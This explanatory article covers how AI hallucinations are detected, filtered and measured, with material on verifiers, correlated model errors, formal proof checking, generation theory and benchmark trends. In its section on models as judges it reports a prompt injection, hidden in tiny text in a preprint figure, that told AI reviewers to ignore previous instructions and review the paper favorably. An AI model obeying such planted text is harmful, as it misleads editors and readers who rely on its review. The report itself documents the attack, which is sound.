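Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, ten answers that split five, three and two by meaning have an entropy of 1.03, and ten answers that all differ in meaning have an entropy of 2.30. A system can withhold answers when the entropy is high. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and question sets, wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a version that did not group answers by meaning and 50% for chance.

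The method finds only errors that vary from sample to sample. A model that learned from thousands of pages that Keir Starmer is prime minister will name him in all ten samples even after he leaves office, so the entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limited their claim to "confabulations", wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Entropy can also be high when every answer is correct, as when a model asked to name a French river gives a different one in each of ten samples.

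Later work has tried to avoid both the blind spot and the need to generate many answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to flag invented names, dates and citations from a model's internal activity as it writes. In long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, the classifier ranked an invented item as more suspicious than a genuine one 90% of the time, against 71% for semantic entropy. It learned from examples that another model had labelled using web search, so it can in principle flag an error that the model would repeat every time. But it needs access to the model's internals, which developers have but most customers do not.

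### Other models and people as judges

A second model can judge almost any kind of text, including advice and summaries for which no exact tool exists. Its approval means only that it found nothing wrong, and the text under review can manipulate it. Retraction Watch reports that Nick Brown, who investigates scientific misconduct, found an instruction hidden in a preprint for any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and review the paper favorably. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the color of the graph. The publisher retracted the paper.

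Human review is hard to rank because it varies so much. An expert can notice that a calculation answers the wrong question, which a calculator cannot, but experts also miss errors and report ones that aren't there. In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems from First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. The company had been confident about one attempt that specialists later judged incorrect, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe making the opposite mistake in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They had reported an apparent error in another OpenAI proof, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar that changed a symbol's meaning from the probability of success to the probability of failure. Their objection was reasonable given the extracted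 text, but it did not apply to the formula in the proof.

### What a filter leaves behind

The value of an imperfect check depends on how often the model producing the answers is wrong. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the check catches, and *f* the share of right answers that the check wrongly rejects. Among the answers that the check accepts:

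error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The denominator is the coverage, the share of answers that pass the check. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong (*e* = 0.20), and the check catches 90% of the wrong answers (*c* = 0.9) but also rejects 5% of the right ones (*f* = 0.05). Then 20 wrong answers and 760 right ones pass. The error rate falls from 20% among all answers to 2.6% among those that pass (20 out of 780), at 78% coverage.

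A second check of the same quality may cut the error rate by another factor of nine or do nothing at all. The outcome depends on how many of the errors missed by the first check it can catch:

| Second check | Missed errors it catches | Coverage | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Makes exactly the same mistakes | 0% | 78.0% | 2.6% |
| Shares some mistakes | 50% | 73.2% | 1.4% |
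| Independent | 90% | 72.4% | 0.3% |

The last two rows assume that the second check wrongly rejects another 5% of the right answers.

By the same formula, false alarms make up a larger share of warnings as models improve. If *e* falls to 0.02, a check of the same quality catches 18 errors in 1,000 answers and rejects 49 correct ones. Nearly three quarters of its warnings are then false, and a user who notices this may start to ignore them.

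Developers can recover the lost coverage by having the model try again after each rejection, but this is risky on hard questions. Suppose the model is wrong 95% of the time on one question, and the check catches 90% of wrong answers and passes 95% of right ones. Each attempt then has a 9.5% chance of producing a wrong answer that passes and a 4.75% chance of producing a right one that passes. If the model keeps trying until something passes, its final answer will be wrong two times out of three.

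### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Different language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of benchmark results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

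Correlated errors weaken any system that accepts an answer because two models agree on it. Suppose each model is wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong choices random, only about 2% of the answers they agreed on would be wrong. Now suppose the second model fails on half the questions the first one fails on, and that when both are wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. About 8% of the answers they agree on would then be wrong. Agreement still helps, since 8% is less than half of each model's 20% error rate, but it is about four times the error rate expected if the models' errors were independent.

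Models that act as judges have a related bias. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that these judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

Checks of different kinds are less likely to miss the same errors. Enomoto (2026), in *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories*, describes an algebra paper whose proofs came mostly from AI models. Several independent AI reviews had approved arguments with gaps that were found only when a model translated the proofs into Lean. The first Lean version depended on extra assumptions that the paper did not make, and these were found only by comparing it with the manuscript. In Browning and colleagues' project, AI models found translation mistakes that human experts had missed. These individual cases do not show how much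 error such combinations remove on average, but they suggest that adding a proof checker or a person to a group of AI reviewers helps more than adding another similar model.

Some mathematicians already work this way. For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed each other's work, Lean checked the proof steps, and the human author checked the main formal definitions and statements. Some comparisons still rest on published results that nobody formalized for the project.

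### Mathematics as the favorable case

Mathematics should suit verifiers better than almost any other field, because a proof contains everything needed to check it. OpenAI tested this at a large scale on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and most results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Many manuscripts came with formal proofs in Lean, but OpenAI warned that some results without a formal proof might contain errors.

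The warning proved correct within a day. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an updated citation. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because nobody had checked all the others.

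By late November, about 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the more than half that Lean had not checked. He also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems the model had failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't work out how often the model produces a false proof, which is *e* in the filter formula.

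The ten results that OpenAI announced in August are a useful comparison because all ten main results had formal proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki examined 18 assessments of them and found no confirmed error in a main result. This is encouraging, although ten selected results are a small sample and the assessments varied in depth. For one result, a reviewer still asked for major revisions even though Lean had accepted the formal proof, because the written argument skipped too many steps for a person to follow and verify.

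Without a formal proof, readers must rely on weaker checks. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was asked about the October release and flagged at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". The result might have contained a real error, or the flag might have been a false alarm, and only an expert or a formal proof could settle which. But a senior mathematician found one of the other papers, on a favorite problem of his, unintelligible.

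### Which everyday questions can anyone check?

Some everyday requests have checks that are nearly as good as a proof. Software can split a bill, convert a time between zones, confirm that a quotation appears in a document or look up whether a train runs at 9:14. For a spreadsheet formula or a short program, a model can write tests and run them. Models can often run all these checks without the user asking, so such errors could become rare well before models can avoid them without tools.

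Most explanations, summaries and advice have no such check. A program can confirm that every name and number in a summary occurs in the original, but not that the summary includes the main point. If someone asks why their boiler keeps losing pressure or whether a job offer is fair, the answer depends on facts that the model may not have and judgments that no tool can settle. Only other models and people can check such answers, and their approval guarantees much less.

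Even in pure mathematics, proof checkers still can't be used on much of the work. Browning and colleagues examined 207 papers from one leading journal and judged that for 30 of them, just stating the main theorem in Lean would require definitions that would take a major research project to write. Translating contracts or news reports into an equally exact language would be harder still, because their words seldom have a single agreed definition.

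### What checking costs

Checking an answer can take much less time than producing it. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 hours to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Checking took longer for Enomoto's paper, for which a model worked day and night for eight days on the first formal version. The computing costs of such checks are likely to fall.

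Human reviewers' time is scarcer. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically take months or years to review a major result. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and one of Browning's co-authors, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). A model that produces hundreds of manuscripts at once can therefore increase the amount of unchecked mathematics even if its error rate is low.

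In ordinary use, a check is worth making if the errors it catches would cost more than the check and its false alarms. Suppose a check costs $1 per answer and redoing a wrongly rejected answer costs $5. With the earlier values of *e* = 0.20, *c* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, checking costs an average of $1.20 per answer, including false alarms, and catches 0.18 errors per answer. It is therefore worthwhile if an uncaught error would cost more than about $7. If the model improves until *e* = 0.02, the same check catches only 0.018 errors per answer, and is worthwhile only if an uncaught error would cost more than about $69.

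Better models reduce the number of tasks worth checking by hand. A bank moving large sums would still check the model's answer, but someone settling an argument in a pub would not, and would repeat any errors in it.

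## Does a model that never invents lose its creativity?

Checks and abstention both suppress some of a model's statements, and some people fear that they would also suppress its originality. The idea that creativity requires tolerating hallucination can mean three things. The first is that the randomness that varies a model's output also causes errors. The second is that a generator able to produce every valid output must also produce some invalid ones. The third is that new ideas are valuable enough to justify some falsehoods. We can test the first claim with experiments and the second with mathematics, while the third depends on what happens to an idea before anyone relies on it.

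### Randomness, variety and error

A language model gives each possible next word a probability and draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one, so a low temperature favors likely words and a high one raises the chance of unlikely words.

The table applies this formula to three invented cases. In a children's story, the hero is a dog, a fox or an owl, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. For a familiar fact, the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and two wrong answers 5% each. For a stranger's birthday, it gives all 365 dates the same probability.

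| Temperature | Two stories share a hero | Familiar fact is wrong | Stranger's birthday is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.6% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 38% | 10% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 35% | 32% | 99.7% |

A higher temperature makes the stories more varied and the familiar fact less reliable. No choice of hero in a story is wrong, so a developer can use a high temperature for stories and a low one for facts. Lowering the temperature doesn't make the birthday reliable, because the model lacks that fact.

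In experiments, temperature had a modest effect on creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) had people rate stories generated at different temperatures. Higher temperatures made the stories slightly more novel and slightly less coherent. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) varied the temperature of OLMo-7B, a small open model, from 0.5 to 2.0 on 250 creative prompts. As the temperature rose, the model's novelty score, which combines originality and quality, first increased because the model wrote less memorized text, then fell as quality dropped. The best temperature varied by task. Both studies measured the quality of creative writing, so they show a trade-off between novelty and coherence but don't show one between novelty and truth.

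There is only indirect evidence on whether training for factual accuracy narrows a model's creative output. *Measuring LLM Novelty* cites a finding that models' word sequences become less original after reinforcement learning from human ratings. But raters also reward other qualities, such as politeness and tidy formatting, so the loss may have nothing to do with accuracy. Miao and Kearns provide more direct evidence. In their experiments, a model hallucinated less but repeated the same few facts, though their method of reducing hallucination was crude. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, penalize false statements in only one, and compare their stories and ideas.

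### Producing valid text without knowing the rules

The mathematical claim about coverage grew out of a game introduced in *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024). In this game, a "language" is any infinite set of strings, which are its valid outputs. An opponent secretly picks a language from a list that the learner knows, then reveals its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each one, the learner must produce a valid string that the opponent has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the learner whether it was right. It succeeds if, from some point on, it makes no errors.

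Suppose the strings are whole numbers. The list contains the language "all whole numbers, positive and negative" and, for every starting number, the language "this number and everything above it". The opponent has revealed 7, 3 and 12, so the true language might start at 3, 2 or −40, or it might have no start. The learner can safely say 8, because 8 belongs to every language that contains 3. It can continue forever without an error by always naming a new number above the smallest one revealed, even if it never learns which language is the true one.

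Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can succeed for every countable list of languages, meaning one whose languages can be numbered first, second, third and so on. Their method considers more of the list at each step and discards the languages that the examples contradict. Among the remaining languages, it finds those contained in every remaining language earlier on the list, and generates from the last of these. Eventually the chosen language is always the true one or a part of it, so every output is valid.

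Early on, the method generates too broadly and produces invalid strings, much as a model hallucinates. Later, it stays valid by drawing on a part of the language that may keep shrinking. This resembles *mode collapse*, in which an image or text generator produces only a few kinds of output. Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether another method could avoid both problems.

### Why complete coverage forces errors

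*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most lists of candidate languages of interest, no method can achieve *breadth* and also stop producing invalid strings. Breadth means that the learner's possible outputs eventually include every valid string it has not seen.

The whole-number game shows why no learner can always meet this requirement. Suppose a learner always ends up producing exactly the valid numbers. The opponent reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on. The true language may start at 0, so the learner must eventually stop producing negative numbers. When it does, the opponent reveals −1 and continues upward until the learner stops producing numbers below −1, then repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. The opponent eventually reveals every whole number, so the true language has no start, yet the learner has wrongly narrowed its output infinitely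 many times. If the learner had ever failed to narrow its output, the opponent could have stopped going lower, and the learner would have kept producing invalid numbers forever.

The theorem holds whether the examples are drawn at random or chosen by a hostile opponent. It applies to any generator that builds text piece by piece, including a language model that can call other software. Letting the generator miss a finite number of valid strings does not help if its output eventually stabilizes.

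But the theorem assumes that the learner sees only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if it also sees examples labelled as invalid, it can achieve both validity and breadth for any countable list of languages. In the whole-number game, the learner starts by producing all numbers. If the opponent ever labels a number as invalid, the language must have a starting point, so the learner switches to the smallest valid number revealed so far and everything above it. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that post-training can supply such negative examples, because graders reject false answers.

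Breadth is also a much stronger requirement than creativity. The cautious learner in the whole-number game never runs out of new valid numbers, and a novelist doesn't need to be able to write every possible novel.

### Errors that never stop

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner must eventually stop making errors, which no chatbot has done. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) lets errors continue forever but limits their rate. For example, a generator that errs only on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on has made 100 errors after 10,000 steps (1%) and 1,000 after a million (0.1%), so its error rate approaches zero even though it never stops making errors. Allowing errors this rare makes it possible to generate from some collections of languages that no learner could handle if its errors had to stop. For every error rate above zero, there is also a collection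 that a learner can handle at that rate but at no lower one.

More errors do not always bring more breadth, so tolerating error does not necessarily make a model more creative. Panigrahi and colleagues measure breadth as the share of the language that the learner produces over the whole game. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, they construct a collection of languages that requires at least that error rate and allows no more than that breadth, however many errors the learner makes.

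These collections contain too many languages to fit on a countable list. Panigrahi and colleagues cite a proof by Kleinberg and Wei that, for every countable list of languages, a learner can stop making errors and still produce half of the language it is learning. No learner can guarantee more, because the opponent may reveal the other half first. All the languages that computer programs can recognize fit on a countable list, since programs are finite texts and can be numbered. The new results therefore don't imply a minimum error rate for any actual chatbot.

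One of their observations does matter in practice. A generator that repeats one valid output 99 times for each new invalid one has an error rate of 1%, but every new idea after its first is wrong. For someone who wants originality, the relevant error rate is the one among new outputs.

### Does innovation imply hallucination?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a broader conclusion within the framework of Kalai and Vempala's original bound. They define a model's *innovation rate* as the total probability it gives to statements absent from its training data. The framework assumes that the training data contain no falsehoods, so every hallucination is an innovation. They prove that innovations are also almost always hallucinations.

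Let *K* be the largest possible number of facts and |*U*| the number of unseen statements. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, so each has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance. A model that gives any probability at all to an unseen statement therefore gives some to a falsehood, with a chance of at least 1 − *K*/|*U*|. They also bound the amount. With probability of at least 1 − δ (where δ is a chosen risk of failure, not the miscalibration term from before):

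hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − *K*/(δ|*U*|))

With 1,000 facts, a million unseen statements and an innovation rate of 10%, the hallucination rate is at least 9%, with 99% probability. If the model spreads its probability over many unseen statements, nearly all of them are false. Concentrating it on a few doesn't help either, because the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones.

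The formula does not include the size of the training corpus. One of Kalai and Vempala's bounds weakened as the corpus grew, so enough data might still have eliminated hallucination even in a model that kept innovating. Das and Srivastava rule that out within the framework. More data can still reduce hallucination if the model then innovates less, because the theorem fixes the share of innovation that is false, not how much a model innovates.

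Das and Srivastava also trained very simple models that predict each word from the previous one to six words, using 2,350 short customer reviews. The share of outputs that judges rejected as reviews closely tracked the innovation rate. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because these simple models often produce gibberish when they depart from their training text, and modern models seldom do.

### Truths that follow from rules

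The innovation theorem depends on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. There are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, so most of their sums may be missing from a training corpus. If 3,817 + 2,254 = 6,071 and 3,817 + 2,254 = 6,072 are both unseen, the assumption makes them equally likely to be true. But a model that has learned to add could keep producing correct unseen sums, with an innovation rate of 100% and a hallucination rate of zero.

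A relaxed version of the theorem allows an unseen statement to be up to *r* times as likely to be true as the average one. The guarantee that the model hallucinates then falls to 1 − *rK*/|*U*|. Suppose each unseen sum has one right answer among 10,000 candidates, making *K*/|*U*| about 1/10,000. Someone who can add is certain of the right answer, so it is 10,000 times as likely to be true as the average candidate. This means *r* = 10,000, which reduces the guarantee to zero.

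Kalai and Vempala limited their bound to arbitrary facts and exempted *systematic* facts, which follow from rules. Few people want a model to guess arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday or lunch. The inventions people value, such as a proof, a melody or a drug molecule, usually have a structure that a model can learn.

### Discovery and its false starts

Scientific conjectures lie between arbitrary and systematic facts, because existing data make some of them more plausible than others without settling which are true. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) calls the plausible ones the *frontier*. Bolder conjectures are less likely to be true, so a model that proposes them produces more falsehoods for each discovery. On average, it produces one falsehood for every nine discoveries if each conjecture has a 90% chance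 of being true, one per discovery at 50%, and nine per discovery at 10%.

Their theory gives the singleton rate, *sr*, a second role. A high rate means that the training data have left much unseen, which makes room for discoveries as well as errors. Leaving out the terms for miscalibration and sample size:

α(1 − ρ) × *sr* ≤ discovery rate ≤ β × *sr*

Here α and β are the lowest and highest chances that a frontier conjecture is true, and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If *sr* is 20%, α is 0.1, β is 0.5 and ρ is 0.5, discoveries make up between 1% and 10% of the output. Uzunoglu and colleagues concede that α and β are hard to estimate.

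They tested the theory by training two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with specified properties. The models trained on data from a November 2024 version of a materials database and were tested on formulas that first appeared in the September 2025 version. A singleton was a training example whose combination of chemical elements appeared only once. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of test materials that gpt-oss-20b found within 16 attempts rose from 21.3% to 27.8%. The same pattern appeared when models had to propose a single change to a DNA sequence that would alter gene activity in a specified way. Repeating the training data three or five times made the models less well calibrated, and the benefit of singletons disappeared.

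On unseen materials from the 2024 database, discoveries and hallucinations rose together, as the theory predicts. On the newer materials, the test that most resembled real discovery, the model made more discoveries and fewer errors. There, 98–99% of its proposals were already unseen formulas, and a higher singleton rate turned some of the wrong ones into right ones.

Better information had a similar effect. The model found 13.9% of the materials when it was given only the elements to use, 27.8% with the full description, and 56.4% with half of a worked explanation. As the information improved, the model made more discoveries, but its 16 attempts contained fewer different formulas.

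This was still an artificial kind of discovery. The full description included the target crystal's geometry with the elements removed, so the task resembled a puzzle with a known answer. A proposal counted as wrong if it differed from the recorded formula, even if it would have met the requirements, so some of the "hallucinations" may have been usable materials.

### Inventing freely, asserting carefully

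Raza Habib, cofounder of the London AI company Humanloop, argued for tolerating some invention at a conference in April 2024. Royle (2024), in *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says*, quotes him as saying that models which create new knowledge must act as "conjecture machines", proposing strange and novel things, and that people should then "be able to filter that in some way". He added that fabrication is not necessarily a terrible thing in creative tasks.

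Habib's argument justifies invention inside a system that has a filter, but not stating the inventions to users as facts. A system can generate many conjectures, discard those that fail a check, and present the rest as established or as ideas, depending on how strong the check was. A guess that the model marks as a guess is not a hallucination, however wild it is. Das and Srivastava likewise suggest that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce hallucination while the model continues to innovate.

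The difficulty is that bold invention needs a very good filter. Take the check described earlier, which catches 90% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones, and apply it to proposals of different quality:

| Proposals that are true | Proposals that pass | Wrong among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 48.6% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 91.2% |

If only 1% of proposals are true, the check must reject about 99.9% of the false ones to keep the error rate among accepted proposals to 10%. A proof checker can do this in mathematics once someone has confirmed that the formal statement is the intended one. Checking a new material may require a simulation or weeks of laboratory work. When every attempt is wrong, as in most of Uzunoglu and colleagues' test cases, even a perfect filter leaves no correct answer.

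The filter must also suit the task. A proof checker can accept a theorem that nobody has stated before, but a citation checker that requires a published source for every claim rejects every new discovery, because no source for it exists yet. An assistant built on such a citation checker would be safer for looking up a drug dose or a court ruling, but it could present a new hypothesis only if it were allowed to label the hypothesis as unverified.

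## Have measured error rates fallen?

Error rates have fallen on tests whose questions stayed the same, but by very different amounts, and partly because models decline to answer more questions. The table compares earlier and later results in three settings: questions answered from memory, summaries of a user-supplied document, and long, multi-step agent tasks. For long tasks, it reports the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizons come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by the research nonprofit METR.

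| Setting | Test and measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | SimpleQA, share of questions answered wrongly | 61% (GPT-4o, October 2024) | 40% (GPT-5-thinking, August 2025) |
| Memory | AA-Omniscience v1, share of questions answered wrongly | 39% (Grok 4, November 2025) | 24% (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) |
| Summaries | Vectara's original test, share of summaries with a hallucination | 3.0% (GPT-4, November 2023) | 0.7% (Gemini 2.0 Flash, April 2025) |
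| Long tasks | METR's 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, 2023) | 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5, 2025) |

OpenAI published both SimpleQA results. The two Vectara figures are only roughly comparable, because the company changed its method of detecting hallucinations between them.

### AA-Omniscience over one year

AA-Omniscience has the most detailed recent record. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has run it since November 2025. Its headline "hallucination rate" is the conditional rate, which covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly. The company also publishes accuracy and a net score, which is the number of right answers minus wrong answers per hundred questions. When the test came out, Jackson and colleagues reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus.

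Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of questions a model answered wrongly. In April 2026, for example, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for GPT-5.5, so it answered 37% of questions wrongly. It declined the remaining 6% or got them partly right. The next table shows the model with the highest accuracy at each date.

| Date and version | Most accurate model | Right | Wrong | Remaining | Conditional hallucination rate |
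|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2025, v1 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% |
| Later in November 2025, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 88% |
| 24 April 2026, v1 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| 5 September 2026, v1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| 1 November 2026, v1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Artificial Analysis rounds its figures, so the calculated shares could be off by a point and the conditional rates by a few points, but the pattern is still clear. Between Grok 4 and Claude Fable 5.1, the share of wrong answers fell from 39% to 24%, while the conditional rate rose from 64% to 73%. Someone who followed only the conditional rate, which is the headline figure, would conclude that the most accurate models had become worse.

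The last row uses a new version of the test, 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had made public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It warns against directly comparing scores across versions, and most models score lower on the new one. Claude Fable 5.1 is an exception, with a net score of 46 on the new version and 43 on the old.

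Even the company's own pages contain odd values. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which would mean the model never gave a wrong answer. The figure at launch was 48%. The launch announcement also gives two different rates for Claude 4.5 Haiku, 28% and 26%.

### More knowledge or more abstention?

A model can make fewer errors by answering more questions correctly or by declining more often. Claude Fable 5.1's improvement over Grok 4 came entirely from correct answers, which rose by 28 per hundred questions. It also left 13 fewer per hundred unanswered or partly answered, which would, if anything, have raised its error rate.

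Google's Gemini models, by contrast, became more accurate but no less prone to guessing. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, compared with 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that the newer model's conditional hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was 88%, no better than the older model's. When either model failed to produce the correct answer, it almost always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer.

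Artificial Analysis measured the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in early 2026, at 55%, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro's 56%. But its conditional rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Together these figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 39 in a hundred to about 22, while right answers fell by about one. If the newer model had declined questions at random, it would have lost many more right answers.

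This is better evidence about abstention than the experiments with small models described earlier, in which training hardly improved the models' judgment about obscure facts. A large model can apparently learn to distinguish many of the facts it knows from those it doesn't. The comparison doesn't show how Google achieved this, and the two models may have known somewhat different facts.

By November 2026 the leading models differed widely in how they balanced getting more questions right against avoiding wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score, 54, with a conditional hallucination rate of 11%. Those figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right and 22% wrong. Per 100 questions, Carbon therefore gives about nine fewer right answers and 17 fewer wrong ones. It is the better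 choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude Fable 5.1 is better when wrong answers do less harm than that, as in a quiz with no penalty for guessing.

A model can also achieve a low rate just by declining to answer. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest conditional rate on the original test, at 1%, according to Jackson and colleagues. Its name suggests that it has about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than the leading models have. A model that small can store few of the facts in this test, so it must have declined to answer nearly every question it didn't know.

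### What a rate of 4.2% would mean

In November 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reported that Carbon had the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The 4.2% figure does not match the 11% that Artificial Analysis gave Carbon on 1 November. It does match the 4% that the same page gave Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon's predecessor, so Voss may have confused the two models.

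The 4.2% figure is easy to misread, whichever model it belongs to. It is the share of wrong answers among only the questions the model didn't get right. If a model gets 45 of 100 questions right, it answers about two of the other 55 wrongly and declines or partly answers about 53. About 5% of the 47 or so full answers it gives are therefore wrong. That is a very low error rate on questions this difficult, but the user gets no full answer more than half the time.

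Argon's accuracy was at most about 49%, because its conditional rate was 4% and its net score was outside the top three, where the third-placed model had 46. Carbon therefore got at least ten more questions in a hundred right than Argon, but the error rate rose from about two in a hundred for Argon to about five for Carbon.

Different measures can thus favor different models from the same company. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon in its headline as the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its net score, although Argon had the lower hallucination rate. According to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*, Google also says that Carbon made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal tests, which outsiders cannot check. Both results could be correct, because a model may stick more closely to its sources and still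 guess more often from memory.

### Reasoning models that hallucinated more

Stronger models do not always make fewer errors. In April 2025 OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, two *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the system card, a technical report published with the models, OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, a test of questions about public figures. The rate for o1, an older reasoning model, was 16%.

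OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more right claims as well as more wrong ones. The scores support this, since o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%). If the hallucination rates are shares of all questions, o1 declined to answer 37% of them and o3 only 8%. On the same assumption, 36% of the answers o3 gave were wrong, against 25% of o1's, so answering more often does not fully explain o3's higher hallucination rate. The explanation for o4-mini is simpler, since a smaller model stores fewer facts.

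In early 2025, Vectara found a similar result for summaries by DeepSeek's models. Hallucinations appeared in 14.3% of those by R1, a reasoning model, and 3.9% of those by V3, a non-reasoning model. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, so the difference must come from post-training. Post-training that rewards correct final answers in mathematics and programming does little to train a model to stay close to a source text or to admit ignorance.

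OpenAI's next models partly reversed the rise. In the company's August 2025 tests on SimpleQA without web search, o3 got 54% of questions right and 46% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong. Most of the drop in errors came from GPT-5-thinking declining to answer about 5% of the questions, whereas o3 declined almost none. The results for the small models compared earlier changed far more, also through abstention.

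Reasoning models have since had both low and high conditional rates. In April 2026, Grok 4.20 in its reasoning mode had the lowest conditional rate on AA-Omniscience, at 17%, while GPT-5.5 at a very high reasoning setting had a rate of about 86%. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, and how the model responds when it lacks a fact depends on how its developer trained it.

### Summaries of a supplied document

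Summarizing is easier, because the source text contains all the information the model needs. Vectara gives each model a set of articles and asks for a summary of each. A detection program then compares each summary with its article and gives it a score between 0 and 1, with anything below 0.5 counted as a hallucination. Details that aren't in the article count against the model even if they are true.

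The program used to detect hallucinations changed during the fall from 3.0% to 0.7%, so the fall may not reflect steady progress. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* replaced the first version of its detector with HHEM-2.1 and kept the earlier results on a separate leaderboard. A different detector can raise or lower every score even if the models stay the same.

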